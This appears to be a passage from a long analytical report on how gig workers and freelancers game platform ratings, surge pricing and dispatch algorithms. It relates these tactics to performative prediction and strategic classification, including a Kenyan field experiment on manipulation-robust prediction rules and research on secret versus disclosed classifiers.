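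Drivers on RideHail had less time to negotiate, so they tried to avoid risky passengers. Some phoned before a pick-up and cancelled if the passenger sounded rude. One driver cancelled after a passenger wrote that they were in a rush, expecting to be blamed if the passenger arrived late. Cancelling too often also carried a penalty, but these drivers preferred that risk to a bad rating.

Once work had begun, freelancers could split a project into several contracts. One freelancer waited until the client was clearly pleased, then suggested closing the contract so that they could rate each other and continue under a new one. Splitting a project adds favourable reviews to the freelancer's profile and secures some of them before anything can go wrong. If the client stays happy, it doesn't raise the average score on a site that weights scores by contract value, as the one in Filippas and colleagues'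 study does.

When a job was going badly, some freelancers returned the money and cancelled, since a client who had paid nothing couldn't leave a rating. A freelancer with eight 5-star ratings and two clients about to give 2 stars would average 4.4, but could keep a 5.0 by refunding and cancelling both jobs. One freelancer, who had failed to finish an app, refunded eight hours' pay and withheld the code until the client gave five stars.

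These last two tactics affect the measurement of inflation differently. A cancelled job leaves neither a score nor a comment, so it raises the average score without widening the gap between scores and comments. A client who trades five stars for a refund may still write an unenthusiastic comment, and Filippas and colleagues' method would then count the extra stars as inflation. Their estimate therefore probably includes some inflation from bargaining as well as from kindness.

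This evidence shows many individuals doing similar things separately, although requests for high ratings are sometimes listed as algorithmic collective action. Cameron and Rahman set out to study individual resistance, so they were less likely to find organised campaigns. Still, they mention that most of the drivers they met did not know any other drivers. Workers shared advice on forums, which spreads a tactic but doesn't commit anyone to using it.

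Freelancers also don't need an organiser to push ratings up, because each one who secures five stars benefits whatever the others do. A driver who logs off alone at an airport, by contrast, gains almost nothing. The harm from high ratings comes later and affects everyone. A perfect score helped a worker stand out when a third of contracts earned one, but when 85% do, workers need one just to avoid looking worse than the rest. Good workers lose most, because clients can no longer see that they are better. Workers also find the constant effort tiring, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022).

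### A score that workers cannot work out

Ratings on one freelance platform were so inflated that nearly all workers had close to five stars, which made it hard for the platform to recommend one over another. The platform responded by hiding how it calculated ratings. Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, followed the change through more than three years of interviews, archival research and observation as a registered user. Rahman explains in Marxist Sociology's *Opaque Algorithms Are Creating an Invisible Cage for Platform Workers* (2021) that under the new system some workers' scores rose after a project and others fell, even when nothing had apparently gone wrong. The most successful workers couldn't work out why either.

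Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited their activity on the platform. Their choice depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their scores had already fallen. Those who relied on it and whose scores had dropped tried to persuade clients to deal with them directly, at the risk of suspension. Those who could manage without it looked for work elsewhere, though no other platform offered the same access to clients.

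Workers could not confirm whether anything they tried made a difference. Rahman (2019), in *Invisible cages*, the doctoral dissertation that preceded the article, calls this "superstitious reactivity". A freelancer might start replying to messages within minutes because their score once rose after a quick reply, without being able to tell whether the reply caused the rise.

The platform had wanted scores to distinguish between workers, and the new scores did vary more. Rahman's interviews show how workers reacted but can't show whether a higher score now meant better work. The reactions left the platform with less information about workers, because jobs arranged privately produced no ratings and freelancers who took fewer jobs received fewer ratings. The platform also earned nothing from the private jobs.

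### Workers rating clients

FindWork let freelancers rate their clients, but these ratings were useless. Freelancers told Cameron and Rahman they always gave clients perfect scores, to show future clients that they themselves were easy to work with. RideHail drivers sometimes gave one star to a passenger they expected to do the same to them. They hoped the company would read the low ratings as a dispute between two people rather than a sign of a bad driver, though they had no direct knowledge of how it treated such cases.

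Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, have rated clients on matters such as pay and fairness on a separate website called Turkopticon. Other workers use the average ratings to decide whose tasks to accept. Unlike asking for five stars, this does not try to change the workers' own scores, and it takes more cooperation because each worker contributes information that mainly helps others. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, predict that clients with better reputations will attract workers more easily, which would give clients a reason to care about such ratings.

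Filippas and colleagues' model suggests that scores on a site like this should inflate less. They expect raters to be more honest when they see themselves as helping fellow users, as reviewers on the restaurant site Yelp do, and when giving a bad rating does them little harm. Both conditions largely hold for a worker who warns others about a client who doesn't pay.

Ratings given by workers also have weaknesses. FairCrowdWork, a later site where workers rated whole platforms, couldn't check at scale that each reviewer had worked on the platform they rated. Turkopticon's creators, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, found that stars were ambiguous even when workers were honest. If one worker thinks $6 an hour is good pay for an online task and another thinks it is terrible, the first may give a client five stars and the second may give the same client one star.

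## Which of these cases are performative prediction

Freelancers who ask for five stars and drivers who log off together both change the data a platform collects about them. That alone does not make either case performative prediction, in which the use of a predictive model changes the data the model will later meet. Three questions help to decide:

- Cause: does the deployed system bring about the change in behaviour, or would workers have acted the same way under a different one?
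- Input: does the changed behaviour enter the system's inputs?
- Learning: does the company fit the system again to those inputs?

| Case | Cause | Input | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge log-offs | Yes, fares rise when drivers disappear | Yes, fewer drivers online | Unknown for the surge price |
| Declined orders | Yes, drivers expect a refusal to raise the pay | Yes, refusals | Unknown for the pay increase; yes for DoorDash's predictions of who will accept |
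| False locations | Yes, dispatch favours nearby drivers | Yes, reported positions | Unknown for dispatch; likely for fraud detectors |
| Ratings | Yes, low scores cost workers jobs | Yes, customers' scores | No for a plain average with a cut-off; unknown for hidden scores |

The answers on cause are based mostly on what workers say about their own motives. The answers on input are more certain, because an app has to record log-offs, refusals, locations and star ratings to work. Learning is the hardest question to settle, because the answer depends on software that the companies mostly keep private.

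### Fixed rules and learned models

Schröder and colleagues assumed a simple surge formula. With 100 customers, 100 drivers and a largest surge of $20, if 40 drivers log off, the formula adds $20 × 40/100 = $8 to the fare. When they return, the surge disappears, and the next day the same counts produce the same fares. The drivers have changed the formula's output without changing its parameters. The company has nothing to retrain, so the question of whether retraining would settle at a stable point doesn't apply.

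With a learned model, a log-off today can change how the system treats drivers next week, including those who took no part. A model that the company fits only once can still be performative, because it may predict badly on the data its own use produces. But the model shapes its own training data only if the company refits it on that data.

A learned model can be as simple as an average. Weinstein (2021), in *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem*, explains that DoorDash can estimate the parking time at a shop by averaging how long drivers took to park there over the past month. That average is a one-parameter model that the company keeps refitting. A worker's star rating is also an average, but the platform compares it with a cut-off that does not change when ratings do.

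Companies also revise their fixed rules. Uber capped the surge at Reagan National after the log-offs became public, and a platform can raise its rating cut-off when scores inflate. A company that revises a rule every few months in response to what workers do is retraining it slowly and by hand.

### What the platforms' engineers describe

Surge pricing is probably less of a fixed rule than the formula suggests. *Real-time Data Infrastructure at Uber* (2021) describes a "complex machine-learning based algorithm" that computes surge multipliers for small hexagonal areas from trip data and the status of riders and drivers within a time window. It does not specify which parts of the algorithm Uber fits to data or how often it refits them. Drivers' log-offs may therefore have changed the algorithm's parameters, or only its output for 20 minutes at a time.

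DoorDash has published more about dispatch. Weinstein describes learned models that predict, for each possible offer, when the food will be ready, how long the driver will take to travel, and how likely the driver is to accept. An optimisation program uses these predictions to choose which driver to ask. If that driver declines, the system looks for another. DoorDash continuously retrains the models, so refusals can become training data for later predictions of who will accept.

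In Sigg and colleagues' model of the #DeclineNow campaign, the app picks idle drivers at random. If nine in ten of them belonged to the campaign, an app that predicted acceptance perfectly would send the $4 offer to the one in ten who would take it. The app would have learned from the campaign's refusals which drivers to avoid, and the pay on those orders would not rise until every willing driver was busy. Real predictions are less accurate, but they also steer low offers toward drivers who are likely to accept them, which tends to keep pay down.

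It is unclear whether the pay increase is a fixed step or a learned price. DoorDash listed pay calculation among its uses of machine learning in slides from 2020, but did not say how pay changes after a refusal. *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* (Feng, Liao and Xie, 2026) describes how the company uses learned forecasts and estimates of how drivers respond to set peak pay, the extra money it offers at busy times. It mentions base pay only as a possible future addition to the system.

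Declined orders also show that the system workers react to may not be the one that learns from them. Drivers refused orders because of the pay rule, but the model that predicts acceptance learned from their refusals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates shifts in data caused by a model's own deployment from shifts with outside causes. For the acceptance model, a campaign against the pay rule is an outside shift, much like rain that keeps drivers at home. The case becomes performative if the model's choice of which drivers get offers then changes how drivers behave, for instance if members give up because the app has stopped sending them offers. One could also treat the whole platform as a single model with one long list of parameters. The campaign would then count as performative from the start, but the theory would be much less useful for deciding what to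 fix.

Fraud detectors are good candidates for performative prediction, because a detector that catches one trick gives cheats a reason to find another, and the new trick then appears in the next set of training data. There is little public evidence of this on gig platforms. Amazon would not say whether it had changed its system after drivers hung phones in trees, so outsiders cannot tell whether a retrained model ended the scheme or an engineer did.

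The clearest feedback loop on any of these platforms arises without workers gaming the algorithm. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, published in July 2025, describes a model that estimates how valuable it is for a driver to be in a given place at a given time. The matching system favours trips that end where this estimated value is high, which changes where drivers are and what trips they make next. Uber retrains the model every week on the resulting data. In trials, the system raised drivers' earnings by 0.52% and cut riders' cancellations by 2.2%, and Uber now uses it in more than 400 cities.

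This system meets all three conditions, although drivers' locations change mainly because the app sends them elsewhere. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* describes a Lyft matching algorithm that goes further by learning from its results in real time. The best-documented performative prediction in ride-hailing is therefore a routine part of dispatch. The tactics that made the news are much harder to classify.

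### When a log-off reaches a forecast

Even if the surge price follows a fixed rule, drivers who log off could still affect a learned model later. This is most likely at airports, because Uber runs several forecasts there.

Uber's *Demand and ETR Forecasting at Airports* describes an early system that told drivers how long they would wait for a ride request. One learned model estimated a new arrival's true position in the queue, and another predicted how many drivers would leave the queue with ride requests every 15 minutes. A simple calculation then combined the two. Suppose a driver is 25th in line and the model predicts 14 requests every 15 minutes. The 25th request would come in the second 15 minutes, so the app shows a medium wait of 15 to 30 minutes.

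Suppose drivers in the car park had been logging off at that hour for weeks. Some passengers saw the higher fare and took the train, so the records show fewer requests than there would have been at the normal fare. If the retrained model predicts 12 requests per quarter-hour instead of 14, that is enough for only 24 drivers in the first half-hour, so the app shows drivers a long wait. Some of them stay in the city, and the airport may then run short of cars even if no one logs off.

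A forecast of earnings would have the opposite effect. Uber's *Forecasting Models to Improve Driver Availability at Airports* (August 2025) describes a model whose inputs include surge prices over the past hour and earnings at the same minute of the week over the past four weeks. A successful log-off one Tuesday evening raises the recorded earnings, so the app may mark the airport as lucrative the following Tuesday. That brings in more drivers, which lengthens the queue and reduces what each driver earns. This can happen even if Uber never refits the model, because past earnings are among its inputs.

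Drivers log off in response to the surge price, so the log-off begins as a disturbance from outside both forecasts. The forecasts become performative when drivers read them and go somewhere else, which changes the queues and earnings that the next forecast uses. Each step is plausible given what Uber has published, but nobody has shown that log-offs set off this chain of events at a real airport. Uber has since replaced the early system with a single model trained on drivers' actual waiting times. Its engineers removed extreme anomalies from those records before training, so some of the distortion may never reach the model.

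Uber was also developing a model that predicts driver shortages up to half an hour ahead, so that the app can call in others nearby. A 20-minute log-off looks like a shortage, so it could bring competitors to the airport just as the fare peaked. If they arrive in time, the predicted shortage never happens, and naively retraining the model on that outcome would count the prediction as an error.

### Goodhart's law, attacks, strikes and ordinary price signals

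Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Inflated star ratings are an example, whether or not a platform trains a model on them. Performative prediction can also occur when nobody targets a measure. For example, a driver who goes to the airport because the app forecasts high earnings there is just trying to find work, but makes the forecast less accurate.

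In an adversarial attack, someone changes an input, usually as little as possible, to get a different answer from a model. Kehrenberg and colleagues count such attacks as performative prediction in a broad sense, because the attacker reacts to the deployed model. In gig work, the effect on the data depends on how many workers game the system. If one driver fakes a location to jump the queue while a thousand others report theirs truthfully, the data as a whole hardly change. If half of them buy an app that fakes their locations, any model trained on the data will learn from many false positions.

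A strike and a surge log-off can look identical in Uber's records, which show who was online but not why. The worldwide strike of May 2019 reduced the number of available cars, and it may have triggered surges and affected later forecasts. But drivers could have held the same strike against a company whose managers set every fare by hand, so it does not meet the causal condition for performative prediction.

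Uber wants drivers to go to surge zones. The surge price causes a driver to move, and the driver's arrival adds to the count of available cars, which helps bring the price down. The move therefore meets the conditions on cause and input as well as a log-off does. If the surge signal comes from a learned forecast that the company refits, the move is performative prediction too. But the count stays informative, unlike with a log-off, because a driver who appears on the map is really there to take passengers. A response can therefore be performative without being a manipulation. Logging off to game a fixed formula is a manipulation but isn't performative.

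### The catalogue of 30 cases

Sigg and colleagues published the broadest collection of evidence, a list of 30 cases of algorithmic collective action, with their model of #DeclineNow. They found the cases by searching forums, Facebook groups, Reddit threads, newspapers and academic papers, and put the list online so that others could add to it.

In eight of the cases, people only share information. For example, Uber drivers ask each other in a group chat whether a surge area shown in the app really pays. These cases do not meet the input criterion unless people act on what they learn, because sharing information does not change what a platform's system takes in. In another 21 cases, people act together, as in the surge log-offs and #DeclineNow. Truck drivers who resist electronic logging devices do both.

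About half of the list concerns gig work. Much of the rest comes from social media, music streaming and search, including a band that asked fans to play silent tracks on Spotify to earn royalties. Sigg and colleagues distinguish tactics aimed at a model's training data from tactics aimed at a system already in use. Tactics of the second kind also work against fixed rules. Their examples of the first kind include fan-fiction writers who published irreverent stories to confuse companies collecting text for AI, but none come from gig work. This fits the table above, where workers' effect on the output is much better documented than any effect on a model's parameters.

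The 30 entries are not all independent, because three rely on the same interviews with Upwork freelancers and another two rely on the same two studies of Chinese couriers. One entry, a technique for confusing facial recognition, was still theoretical. The list also does not record whether each tactic worked, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it.

### What gets reported

Even a list that included outcomes would give a distorted success rate, because reporters are more likely to hear about successes. A log-off that fails after three minutes is barely newsworthy, and the drivers involved have little reason to mention it. Suppose 100 groups of drivers try to trigger a surge and ten succeed. If the press learns of five successes and only two of the 90 failures, the tactic appears to work 71% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

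Some successes also go unreported, because drivers with a reliable method would want to keep it secret, as the annoyance over the publicity for "Surge Club" suggests. The reported cases may therefore over-represent groups too large to keep a secret and campaigns such as #DeclineNow that needed publicity to recruit, so press reports can't show whether manipulation is common or rare.

Forums add a different problem, because people post plans, boasts and guesses there as well as accounts of what they have done. To check whether anyone followed a call to log off at nine, a researcher would need to know how many drivers were online at 8:59 and at 9:01, and Schröder and colleagues note that such figures are not public.

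The companies have those figures, but they choose what to publish. Their engineering posts are good evidence that a model existed and of what went into it, because engineers have little reason to invent a system's inputs. But companies also use the posts to recruit staff, and the posts rarely say much about failures. Some are several years old, so DoorDash's dispatch system may no longer work as Weinstein described it in 2021.

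### How to identify a performative effect

Platforms change prices and pay in response to the conditions they are trying to influence, so more data of the usual kind would not be enough to measure the effects of those changes. Sajin (2021), in *Managing Supply and Demand Balance Through Machine Learning*, presents DoorDash data in which very high incentives coincide with fewer hours worked, probably because drivers stay home in bad weather and on holidays, when the company offers the most. A model fitted to this data without accounting for weather and holidays would wrongly estimate that higher pay makes drivers work less.

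To avoid this error, Feng and colleagues ran an experiment in which a small share of drivers got $1 more or $1 less in peak pay. This measures individual responses well, but it would miss a joint log-off, because a few drivers with a different pay rate cannot change the price for a whole car park. For effects that spread between drivers, DoorDash uses switchback experiments, which randomly alternate the rule for an entire area between periods. If the periods were short, these would also miss much of the effect, because drivers may need weeks to work out a new rule, and a group that has learned to log off together will not forget how when the old rule returns.

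A better test would assign whole airports at random and run for months. To study log-offs, Uber could let the surge price react within a minute at some airports and after 15 minutes at others, then count how often many waiting drivers went offline together and soon came back. This would show whether the pricing rule causes drivers to log off together and so change the data it takes as input. To test whether a waiting-time forecast is performative, Uber could keep pricing the same everywhere and show drivers forecasts from model A at half of the airports and from model B at the rest. If queues and ride requests then differed between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the data distribution D(θ) would depend on the model's parameters θ, as the theory assumes.

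To isolate the effect of learning, Uber could also freeze the forecast at half of the airports in each group and retrain it at the others. Any lasting difference between the two halves would come from the feedback loop. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides methods for calculating confidence intervals and testing hypotheses when predictions affect what they predict, but checks them only in numerical experiments.

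Researchers outside the companies have mostly had to rely on accidents, such as the outage that hid Uber's heatmap from some drivers. The outage changed where those drivers went, but researchers could not tell from it whether any model later learned from the change. The alternative is for researchers to set the rules themselves, as they did in a field experiment in Kenya.

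## Do individuals respond as the theory says: costs, knowledge and secrecy

For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a phone app that paid people according to what it predicted about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and randomly assigned the rules that set their pay. This let them measure how much changing behaviour costs people and how well people know the rule, both of which theorists of strategic classification usually assume.

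The app imitated digital lenders, which decide how much to lend customers based on how they use their phones. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Customers have good reason to study how these lenders make decisions. In a case that Björkegren and colleagues cite, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm over several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid small rewards instead.

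### A new rule every week

The app recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, from the calls they made to the battery level. Each Wednesday it offered every participant a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday. In control weeks, people received a flat payment whatever they did. In other weeks the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers varied the behaviour and the amount at random, and sometimes deducted money instead.

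From November 2019 to January 2020, the challenges became more like a real lender's decisions. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that they were, for instance, high earners, intelligent or married. Half of these challenges used a standard rule, and half used one that took gaming into account. Some participants learned only which trait the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula and sliders that showed how much they would earn if they made more calls or sent fewer texts.

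### How far a reward moves people

Let x be the number of texts a person naturally sends in a week, and x* the number they send under the rule. The rule pays α + βx*, where α is a fixed amount and β is the reward per text. Björkegren and colleagues assume that the manipulation cost grows with the square of the change, so the person chooses x* to maximise

α + βx* − ½C(x* − x)².

C measures how hard the behaviour is to change. One more text earns β, and the extra cost of sending it is C(x* − x), which rises with every text. The person stops when the two are equal, so

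x* = x + β/C.

The estimated C for sending texts was 0.035, with money measured in cents. A reward of one cent per text should therefore lead a person to send about 29 extra texts (1/0.035). Those texts would earn the person 29 cents and cost about 14 cents' worth of money and effort.

With several behaviours, β becomes a list of rewards and C a matrix, and the formula becomes x* = x + C⁻¹β. The matrix can also show whether changing one behaviour makes another easier to change, but the researchers could not estimate these links precisely, so they set them to zero.

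The random rewards supported the assumption about costs reasonably well. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as the formula implies, although people seemed to respond less to deductions. The table shows some of the estimated costs and the change each implies for a typical person.

| Behaviour | Estimated C | Change for a reward of one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
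| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 more |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 more |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | practically none |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, and making calls was easier than getting others to ring. Texts received were almost as easy to change as texts sent, presumably because friends reply. A reward for missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring. It is difficult to compare how hard it is to change behaviours measured in different units, since lengthening the average call by a second means changing every call.

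Many of the direct measurements behind these estimates are imprecise. In a simple regression, each additional cent per text produced 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16.1, so that result alone could be due to chance. But taken together, the responses to the rewards were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Hardt and colleagues' original theory requires the designer to know these costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on these guesses still removed most of the avoidable error in predicting income, but it made no difference in predicting intelligence.

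### Why differences between people do the damage

People in Nairobi did not respond equally to rewards. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier to change their behaviour. When differences that the researchers could not explain are also counted, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. This variation makes prediction harder, because if everyone responded to a reward by sending 29 more texts, the app could subtract 29 from each person's total and predict as well as before.

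In an invented example, each person's income score equals the number of calls they naturally make in a week, which has a standard deviation of 10. Half of them never change their calls for money. The other half have the same average income, but they make 20 extra calls if each call adds a full point to the score, and proportionally fewer if it adds less.

At a full point per call, the second group gains 20 points. The app can subtract the average gain of 10 from everyone, but then half of the scores are 10 points too high and the rest are 10 too low. It would be just as accurate if it ignored calls and gave everyone the average score. If each call adds only 0.59 points, the second group games the rule with about 12 extra calls, worth 7 points. After the app subtracts the new average gain, gaming puts each score off by only 3.5 points. Calls now count for less than they should, which adds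 another error, but the typical error still falls from 10 points to 5.4.

This is how a strategy-robust rule works. A standard rule minimises the average of (y − α − βx)², where y is what the institution wants to predict. The robust rule minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/C))²,

with C varying from person to person. It therefore fits the data that the rule is expected to produce. In the terms of performative prediction, the designer is estimating the distribution map and looking for the performatively optimal rule.

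When there are several features, the robust rule also shifts weight towards those that are harder to fake. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to make gaming damaging, a standard rule gave one behaviour a weight of 3.01 and a related behaviour, which was twice as hard to change, a weight of 0.10. The standard rule's average squared error was 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. The robust rule gave the two behaviours weights of 0.29 and 0.50. Its error was higher on the original data, at 7.27, but only 6.86 after people responded.

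The change was milder in the rules the app used to guess income. The standard rule added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and deducted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107. It dropped the reward for texts received and deducted 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a count that was harder to change.

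Gaming can also help an institution when the people who find it easy are the ones the institution is looking for. If an app is meant to identify people with technical skills, and those people are better at gaming it, the robust method can give more weight to a behaviour that is easy to fake.

### How accurate the rules were

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing what the app paid people with what it would have paid based on their true characteristics. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in dollars, with standard errors in brackets.

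| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Income, standard | 3.55 (0.25) | 3.68 (0.18) |
| Income, robust | 3.53 (0.22) | 3.48 (0.20) |
| All characteristics, standard | 3.78 (0.08) | 4.64 (0.17) |
| All characteristics, robust | 3.71 (0.07) | 4.13 (0.13) |

Across all characteristics, the robust rules had an 11% smaller error than the standard ones when participants could see the formula (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). When the rules were secret, the robust ones did 2% better, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.089).

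Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) compared with keeping it secret. Switching to a robust rule and disclosing it raised error by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points) from the same baseline. Compared with its own secret version, the robust rule's error rose by 11%. The 2023 revision of an earlier version of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), put the increases from disclosure at 17% and 6%. The experiment had ended by then, so the later change must come from the analysis.

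The model predicted the direction of people's responses better than their size. When participants could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded. But the model predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rules' error to $7.78, and the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was much closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13.

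Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) conclude in an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that their method works by avoiding rules that are prone to gaming, and that exact costs may not be essential. The appendix also describes payment limits that may have contributed to the overestimate. Nobody could earn more than 1,000 shillings from a challenge, so participants who reached the limit had no reason to continue.

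People who did not know the formula mostly guessed badly. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the direction that the secret rule rewarded. Most changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but clearer moves in the wrong direction made up 21.1% of all estimates, compared with 14.0% for clearer moves in the right direction. For example, participants trying to look rich may have sent more texts without knowing that the app deducted money for texting.

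### What a week in Nairobi leaves out

Each challenge lasted only a week, and payments under the disclosed rules averaged less than $4, close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya. A driver who depends on an app for a living has far more reason to study it, and has months to do so. The researchers also limited what participants could learn from earlier weeks by never giving them a secret rule for a characteristic after showing them a disclosed rule for it.

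Each person's pay depended only on their own phone, so the experiment could not test the kind of coordination that raises surge prices. Participants could ask friends to ring them, but they did not need a large group to join in. The measured costs are also for people acting without special software. A shared tool, like those that fake a driver's location, could quickly make a difficult behaviour much easier.

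Björkegren and colleagues chose the characteristics partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed enough to compare. As they acknowledge, this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming, so disclosing a rule may reduce its accuracy less elsewhere. Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation in income, and a more accurate rule could lose more accuracy.

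### When some people do not respond

In Nairobi, every extra call earned a little more money. Strategic classification usually concerns yes-or-no decisions, where the standard theory predicts that people either change their features just enough to be accepted or do not change them at all. In the university example, if the cut-off is known to be 50 books, every family with 11 to 49 buys enough to have exactly 50, leaving no homes in that range.

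In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out that real data often show no such gap. Many American lenders used a cut-off of 620 for their best loans, but credit scores from 2003 form a smooth curve on both sides of it. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, and researchers found no cluster of ratings just above the points where they round up. Scores in New York's school exams did jump at the pass mark until 2012, because teachers who knew the mark adjusted grades to reach it. After the state changed the grading procedure, the jump disappeared, though students still knew what they needed to pass.

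These examples show that perfect responses are rare, but people may still respond imperfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that lenders also use other information and different cut-offs, which would blur any jump at 620. The teachers behaved much as the theory predicts because they had the knowledge and control it assumes.

Even a few people who do not respond can change the theory's conclusions. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that performatively stable rules no longer exist when any randomly chosen fraction of the population is not strategic. The university's cut-off of 89 books shows why. If every family responds, the university sees no mistakes in its data and has no reason to change the rule.

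Now suppose one family in ten never buys books to gain admission. Some of these families have 50 to 88 books, so they deserve places but miss the cut-off. A university that fits a new rule to these data will lower the cut-off to 50 to admit them. Strategic families with 11 to 49 books then buy enough to reach 50, and the best fit becomes 51, which excludes them. They buy up to 51, and the university has to raise the cut-off again. Once the cut-off is so high that most of the families who buy up to it deserve admission, the main error is again rejecting deserving families who never buy books. The best fit then returns to 50, so no cut-off is the best fit to the data it produces.

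This depends on people clustering exactly at the cut-off. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a "noisy response" model, in which each person acts as if the rule's parameters were θ + ξ instead of θ, where ξ is a random error that averages zero. Under this model, some families aim for 45 books and others for 55, so a small change in the cut-off changes the data only slightly. A stable rule then exists even if some people never respond.

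Noise also lowers the social burden on qualified people. The cut-off of 89 was right only because every family with 50 or more books would buy enough to reach it. If some do not, the cut-off excludes people who deserve places and makes the others spend heavily. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a broad class of models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth, and prove that, of these, the standard assumption leads to the rule with the highest social burden. An institution that overestimates how cleverly people respond will therefore be too strict.

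The experiment in Kenya supports part of this model. People differed a great deal, and when the researchers left the unexplained differences out of their own model, it predicted the accuracy of disclosed rules no better than one that assumed nobody would respond. If errors average zero, though, most people should move in the right direction, but those who faced secret rules moved in the wrong direction more often than the right one. They may have shared a mistaken idea of how a rich or intelligent person uses a phone.

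### When the rule is secret

A shared mistake can be costly for the institution too. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* examines an institution that designs a robust rule, f, but keeps it secret. People estimate the rule from cases they know about, such as friends who got a loan, and respond to that estimate, f̂. The price of opacity is the extra error that results:

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where the first term is the error of rule f when people respond to f̂, and the second is its error when they respond to f itself. If the difference is positive, the institution would be more accurate if it published the rule.

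Suppose the university keeps its cut-off of 89 books secret and families believe it is 85. The two cut-offs give different results only for homes with 85 to 88 books, but the four-book error affects every qualified family with fewer than 89. Those with 50 to 84 books buy enough to reach 85 and stop, and those with 85 to 88 think they already have enough. The university rejects all of these families, although it would have admitted them all if it had published the cut-off.

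*In the Dark* calls the people whose result changes in this way the enlargement set. Secrecy can correct some of the disclosed rule's mistakes and cause new ones, but it cannot correct more mistakes than that rule makes. It must therefore increase the total number of mistakes if the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the group that the disclosed rule misjudges. For example, if the disclosed rule misjudges 5% of people and secrecy changes the result for 15%, secrecy corrects the result for at most 5% and makes it wrong for at least 10%.

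Secrecy can also help. Suppose the university had naively set its cut-off at 50, which would let in unqualified families who knew it. If those families believed the cut-off was 45, they would stop there, and the university would correctly reject them. If they believed it was 55, many would get in. Whether secrecy helps depends on people's mistaken beliefs, which the institution usually does not know.

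In Nairobi both kinds of rule, including the robust ones, were more accurate when secret. The theorem's condition need not hold there, so this result doesn't contradict it. The app's payments varied gradually, so someone who fell slightly short of a target lost a few cents instead of the whole reward. Participants also had little chance to learn a secret rule from other people's results, and may have had no good estimate of it to act on. A platform that removes drivers whose rating falls below 4.6 is more like the university, because a driver who aims for 4.5 loses the account.

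### What workers learn from one another

Gig workers have more information than the participants in Nairobi had. They see the results of their decisions every day and compare them in forums and chat groups, as #DeclineNow's members and the drivers in Lagos did. People subject to secret credit scores have also pooled information. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* mentions a German project that collected personal data from volunteers to reconstruct the formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company.

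Drivers who pool their data can detect effects that would take one driver much longer to find. Suppose a driver wants to know whether some habit raises offers by an average of $0.25, when offers vary with a standard deviation of $2. Comparing 800 offers with the habit and 800 without it would give a standard error of $0.10, small enough to detect the effect. At 30 offers a day, one driver would need more than seven weeks to collect that data, while a group of 100 would need about half a day. This works only if the drivers face the same rule, so it is less useful where an app calculates pay separately for each worker.

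More data do not help if the sample is misleading. Workers are more likely to post about an offer that rose from $4 to $8 than about one that stayed at $4, so forum members can become confident of an effect that doesn't exist. They may then continue a habit without being able to tell whether it works, like the freelancers Rahman studied.

Drivers who all read the same forum post also make the same mistake about the effect of refusing jobs, which shifts the data just as a coordinated campaign would. If they guessed independently, some would overestimate the effect and others would underestimate it, much as noisy response assumes. The main analysis in *In the Dark* assumes a single shared estimate, so on this point it describes a busy forum better than noisy response does.

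Workers outside these groups, like most of the drivers Cameron and Rahman met, are at a disadvantage. *In the Dark* uses data on loan requests to show that secrecy can do disproportionate harm to people with few social connections, because they have fewer examples to learn from. A secret rule on a ride-hailing platform partly rewards drivers for their social connections rather than their driving.

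### Secrecy, disclosure and the European directive

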